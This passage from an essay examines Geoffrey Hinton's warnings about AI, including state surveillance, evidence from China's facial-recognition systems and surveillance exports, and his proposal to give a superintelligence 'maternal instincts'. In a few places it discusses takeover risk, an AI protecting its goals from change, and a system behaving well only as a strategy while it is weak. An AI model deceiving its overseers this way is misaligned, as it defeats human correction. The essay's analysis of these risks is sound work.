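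Marx also argued that ChatGPT was nowhere near being able to think, so worrying about superintelligence was a waste of attention. Progress since then has weakened this part of his argument. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and Hinton's first employee at Google Brain in Toronto, made a similar criticism that relies less on that claim. He told Toronto Life that once people believe AI might kill everybody within a few years, "it's really hard to talk about anything else". That could be true even if Hinton is right about the danger, though Frosst doubted that he was and said that large language models "don't have the potential to go rogue".

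In the Edinburgh interview, Hinton said he concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many still called this one science fiction. That is a sensible way for a campaigner to divide his time. But people can recognise a danger without doing anything about it, and the public had known about the N.S.A.'s programmes for a decade.

### Why he did not speak sooner

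Hinton's main explanation is that he did not believe the danger was close. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him telling CNN that he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized" that these systems were getting smarter than people. Metz dates this change of mind to 2022, while Hinton has since dated it to the beginning of 2023. On either date, he waited months rather than years before resigning.

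He also told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He had therefore signed neither of that spring's two open letters about AI, one of which called for a six-month pause in developing new systems. Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague who worked at the AI company Anthropic, had urged him to speak up. Hinton later wrote to the mother of a frightened teenager that, given what he believed, "it would be irresponsible not to speak out".

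The resignation was less of a protest than the headlines suggested. Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewer that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. In 2025 he told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75. So he gave up little by leaving, which was part of what annoyed the critics who had seen Gebru lose her job.

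His explanation is believable for the risk of losing control of AI, where his timeline had moved by decades. He did not need one for state misuse, since he had been telling reporters about it since at least 2015. But he has not explained why that fear, which he held throughout his last eight years at Google, never led him to comment publicly on the company's own dealings with governments.

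## The prediction and Hinton's views since 2024

Since leaving Google, Hinton has spoken publicly mostly about loss of control, but he still has the fear he described to Bostrom. In June 2024 he told a technology conference in Toronto that he had talked most about the existential threat, "but that's not the most urgent part". Deschamps reports in *Surveillance risks posed by AI among the technology's most urgent problems* that Hinton then said AI would be very good at surveillance and could help authoritarian regimes stay in power, in some cases beyond the reach of even a supreme court. He had ranked the dangers in much the same way when he spoke to the *Guardian* nine years earlier.

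### The Nobel speech

Hinton made the point again in Stockholm in December 2024, when he and the Princeton physicist John Hopfield received the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. BetaKit published the text of his banquet speech in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*. He said that AI was "already being used by authoritarian governments for massive surveillance", and that people might soon also use it to make terrible viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He asked governments and international organisations to give these risks "urgent and forceful attention", then turned to the longer-term threat from machines cleverer than people.

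In 2015 he had said that political systems "will" terrorize people, and now he said that the surveillance had begun. He had also narrowed the accusation from "political systems" to authoritarian governments. This was tactful in a speech that asked governments for help, but it exempted democracies, and his 2015 example had come from one. He also does not always include surveillance when he lists AI's risks. Four days before the banquet, in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, published by the Nobel Prize website, he discussed job losses, fake videos, cyberattacks, engineered viruses and biased parole decisions, but not surveillance.

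Hinton expects governments to misuse AI, but he now also looks to them to make it safer. In Toronto he called them "the only thing powerful enough" to make big companies spend serious money on safety. Constantin (October 2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Any such body would depend on these same governments, and he has said much less about how to restrain them. When asked in Toronto how the world could counter AI's problems, he conceded that "for most things, I have no idea what they should do".

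### What would count as terrorizing people

The 2015 forecast was vague, so whether it has come true depends partly on how one interprets it. To terrorize people is to control them through fear. A government does this when it uses AI to find and punish its opponents and other people, seeing this, keep quiet. Merely owning many smart cameras is not enough. Hinton's own example, the N.S.A., fits this definition poorly because the agency collects communications in secret, and people can't be frightened by surveillance they don't know about until someone like Snowden reveals it.

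The use of AI in war is mostly a separate matter, though bombing terrifies civilians too. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study that looked at both military and domestic uses. One of its cases is Lavender, an Israeli military system for recommending targets, whose users can act on a recommendation without much human review. Another is Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow Metro pay with their faces, and which police have used to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests. Sfera is much closer to Hinton's remark, because his example was an intelligence agency rather than an army.

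The gravest case, and the one that best fits Hinton's prediction that political systems would use AI to terrorize people, is Xinjiang, in western China. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authorities there monitor the Uyghur population with a system that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores.

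### Facial recognition and unrest in China

It is harder to establish whether the technology makes people more obedient. The best-known attempt is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They compared these purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

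When unrest in a prefecture (a district usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. This makes it difficult to tell whether the AI reduces unrest. If police buy AI where there is more unrest, the places with the most AI will also have a lot of unrest, even if the AI is suppressing some of it.

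Beraja and colleagues got round this with the weather. Some weather makes protest more likely, and no police force controls it. They used weather records, together with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture should have had. Then they checked whether the same push towards unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. Simplified, their model is:

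unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

Here "weather" means weather that favours unrest, "AI" means the stock the police had built up by the previous quarter, and the units are standard deviations from the average. The estimates were about 0.92 for a and about −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, one extra unit of "weather" adds 0.92 units of unrest. In a prefecture with a stock one standard deviation above average, it adds 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 units, a quarter less.

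AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to well-run places buying more software and having fewer protests. Where police had stocked up on high-resolution cameras as well as AI, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. The figure of a quarter is still rough. In the simplest version of the model it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the decision to buy AI, unlike the weather, is not a matter of luck.

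The paper also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs, which suggests that the technology makes repression cheaper. Firms that won security contracts after local unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software two years later, including software for ordinary commercial customers. Hinton told Ford in 2018 that AI's harms were a matter of social systems rather than technology. In China the two have been hard to separate, because the state helped to pay for better AI as it sought more control.

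A later study, the 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports the main result and suggests how it comes about. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and matched them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more capacity for facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition did not reliably reduce a city's total. They discouraged protest within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched spots, but may have moved some of it nearby. The researchers suggest that facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers before a protest grows. If so, more of the effect comes from stopping a few people early than from general fear. The comparison between cities shows only a correlation, though, and cities that buy the technology may differ in other ways.

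Carrozza and colleagues are more sceptical. They note that public dissent in China, as tracked by the China Dissent Monitor, has kept rising while surveillance has deepened. In 2022 protests against the Covid lockdowns spread across the country and ended in open criticism of the central leadership. The statistical studies could still be right, because facial recognition could prevent some protests while unpaid wages and demolished homes provoke a larger number of new ones. But the rise in dissent is a good reason to doubt that software has frightened the population into silence. Beraja and colleagues themselves say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. The party also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, as it did long before it had any AI.

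### Other countries

Surveillance AI has spread well beyond China. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals in the technology from 2008 to 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies did not show this pattern, nor did trade in other advanced technologies such as robotics. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions but may not have caused it, since a government that is dismantling its courts may well buy cameras as part of the same project. The data also come largely from what companies chose to announce.

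Carrozza and colleagues think these buyers matter more than China. China spent decades building its system on top of a large human apparatus, but a government without one can now buy the main components off the shelf.

Established democracies also use the tools. The *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, from the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, reports that Indian police sent vans with 360-degree cameras to mass youth protests over leaked exam papers and checked faces in the crowd against police databases. Activists have challenged this in court. Scanning a crowd falls short of terrorizing it, but a government would need to do it first, and a student with something to lose might reasonably stay at home because of it.

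So Hinton was right, in the sense that some political systems now use AI to frighten and punish people. It was not a daring forecast, since Chinese security agencies were already buying facial recognition when he made it. It is much less clear how much difference AI has made. Nobody can observe what Xinjiang would be like without it, and earlier dictatorships carried out mass repression with informers and card indexes. When a protest doesn't happen, there is no record of whether people were afraid, under arrest or content. Most of the measurements are also of facial recognition, and those in *AI-tocracy* stop in 2020. They leave out the use that Hinton's 2015 keynote brought to mind, in which a program reads and understands everybody's messages, and an agency doing that well would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

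### From the baby to maternal instincts

Hinton has based a proposal about loss of control on the example of a baby controlling its mother, which he mentioned in passing in 2015. In his Nobel interview, he still called this "the only good example I know of" in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He didn't find it very comforting because, he said, a mother is not much more intelligent than her baby, and it took a lot of evolution to give the baby that control.

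At that point he compared making an AI behave to bringing up a child, and said the main method was to show it good behaviour. He complained that companies trained chatbots on everything they could get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no sensible parent would use to teach a child to read.

By the end of 2025 he had swapped the roles. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother," he told Zhao. Under this plan, developers would stop trying to keep a superintelligence obedient and instead try to build one that cares more about people than about itself. The AI would be in charge, roughly as a mother is, and would give people what they need because it wanted them to have it. Hinton expected the heads of technology companies to resist, since most of them assume that humans must always be in control.

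A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code to remove the instinct, but Hinton said it would not want to. He said most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts, even if life would be easier without them.

Hinton's reply is stronger than it may sound. Bostrom warned that a system will protect its goals from change, and Hinton's reply uses that tendency to people's advantage. A machine that really cares about humans can foresee that deleting the instinct would hurt them, so it leaves the instinct alone. But the argument only works if the developers get the instinct right, because the machine will protect a slightly wrong instinct just as firmly.

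It also doesn't explain how to give an AI the instinct. Hinton stressed in the Nobel interview that nobody programs what a neural network learns, because the network extracts it from data. Developers could reward caring behaviour in training, but, as Bostrom also argued, a system may behave well only as a strategy while it is weak. And a mother cares for her own child in particular. In Toronto Hinton had said that "some people think it's good to drop 2,000-pound bombs on children", that others don't, and that "you can't align with both of them". An AI with maternal feelings towards everyone would presumably refuse to help a secret police force, but one that a government had trained to feel them only for loyal citizens might be the worst tool of state misuse yet.

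Still, the proposal is more hopeful than Hinton's remark "I am in the camp that is hopeless", if he was talking about controlling AI. In the Nobel interview he said it was crazy to claim that everything would be fine, and equally crazy to claim that AI would inevitably take over.

### How long he thinks is left

In the same interview Hinton gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years. Then he noticed that this had been his guess a year earlier, and changed it to four to 19 years. That means roughly 2028 to 2043, and even 2043 is 27 years before the earliest date he gave Bostrom. If he has kept to those dates, two to 17 years were left in December 2026.

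He has since sounded more urgent. According to the headline of *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he expects machines much smarter than people "soon". In November 2026 he thought the field was close to AI that can develop its own successor without human help, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). His record is a reason for some caution about the exact years. In 2015 he greatly underestimated how fast AI in general would progress, and in 2016 he overestimated how quickly it would learn to read medical scans. He now says his timing on the scans was off by a factor of two or perhaps three, according to the website Stellar Moments' notes on a BBC interview.

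### Discovery and regret

In Stockholm, Hinton told a story that illustrates what he had meant by "sweet", though he didn't use the word. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski found a way for Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, to learn. He said it was "such an elegant learning algorithm" that they were convinced it had to be how the brain works. They expected a Nobel Prize in medicine for it, but the brain turned out not to work that way.

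Nobody at the ceremony suggested that scientists should resist this kind of attraction. BetaKit reports that Astrid Söderbergh Widding, chair of the Nobel Foundation's board, recalled the atomic bomb as a sign that basic research put into practice "isn't only for good", but said that free research must continue. In his interview that week, Hinton advised young researchers to hold on to an unpopular idea until they had worked out why it was wrong, and did not suggest giving one up because of what other people might do with it.

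Asked what he could have done differently, Hinton said he would like to have worried about the existential threat sooner. He explained that it had seemed too distant to need attention yet. He did not say he wished he had stopped his work. His regret also didn't concern state misuse of AI, which he had been worrying about all along.

The BBC later asked him whether he would undo his work. According to the Stellar Moments account, he said no, because "it would have been developed without me", and said he might have sped it up "by a week or so". This is a stronger version of his "normal excuse" from 2023, and the estimate of a week is hard to believe given his early decades of work in an unpopular field.

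In November 2026 he went further about AI itself, in a remark that TechRadar used as a headline: "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it." He had not said anything so sweeping to Bostrom. The remark doesn't contradict what he told the BBC, since he can believe both that the world would be better off without AI and that his own refusal to work on it would have changed nothing. He thought there was still time to act, but that governments might not regulate AI properly until something serious had gone wrong, such as an attack that shut down the financial system or the power supply.

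Later that month Hinton told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, and that he wanted development to slow down. Kennedy asked him about Anthropic, which warns of the dangers but builds the technology anyway, on the grounds that China might otherwise build it first. Hinton was glad of the warnings but not convinced by the argument, which resembles his own excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He could fairly reply that one professor giving up in 2015 would not have slowed development, whereas the few leading companies could slow it a great deal if they stopped together.
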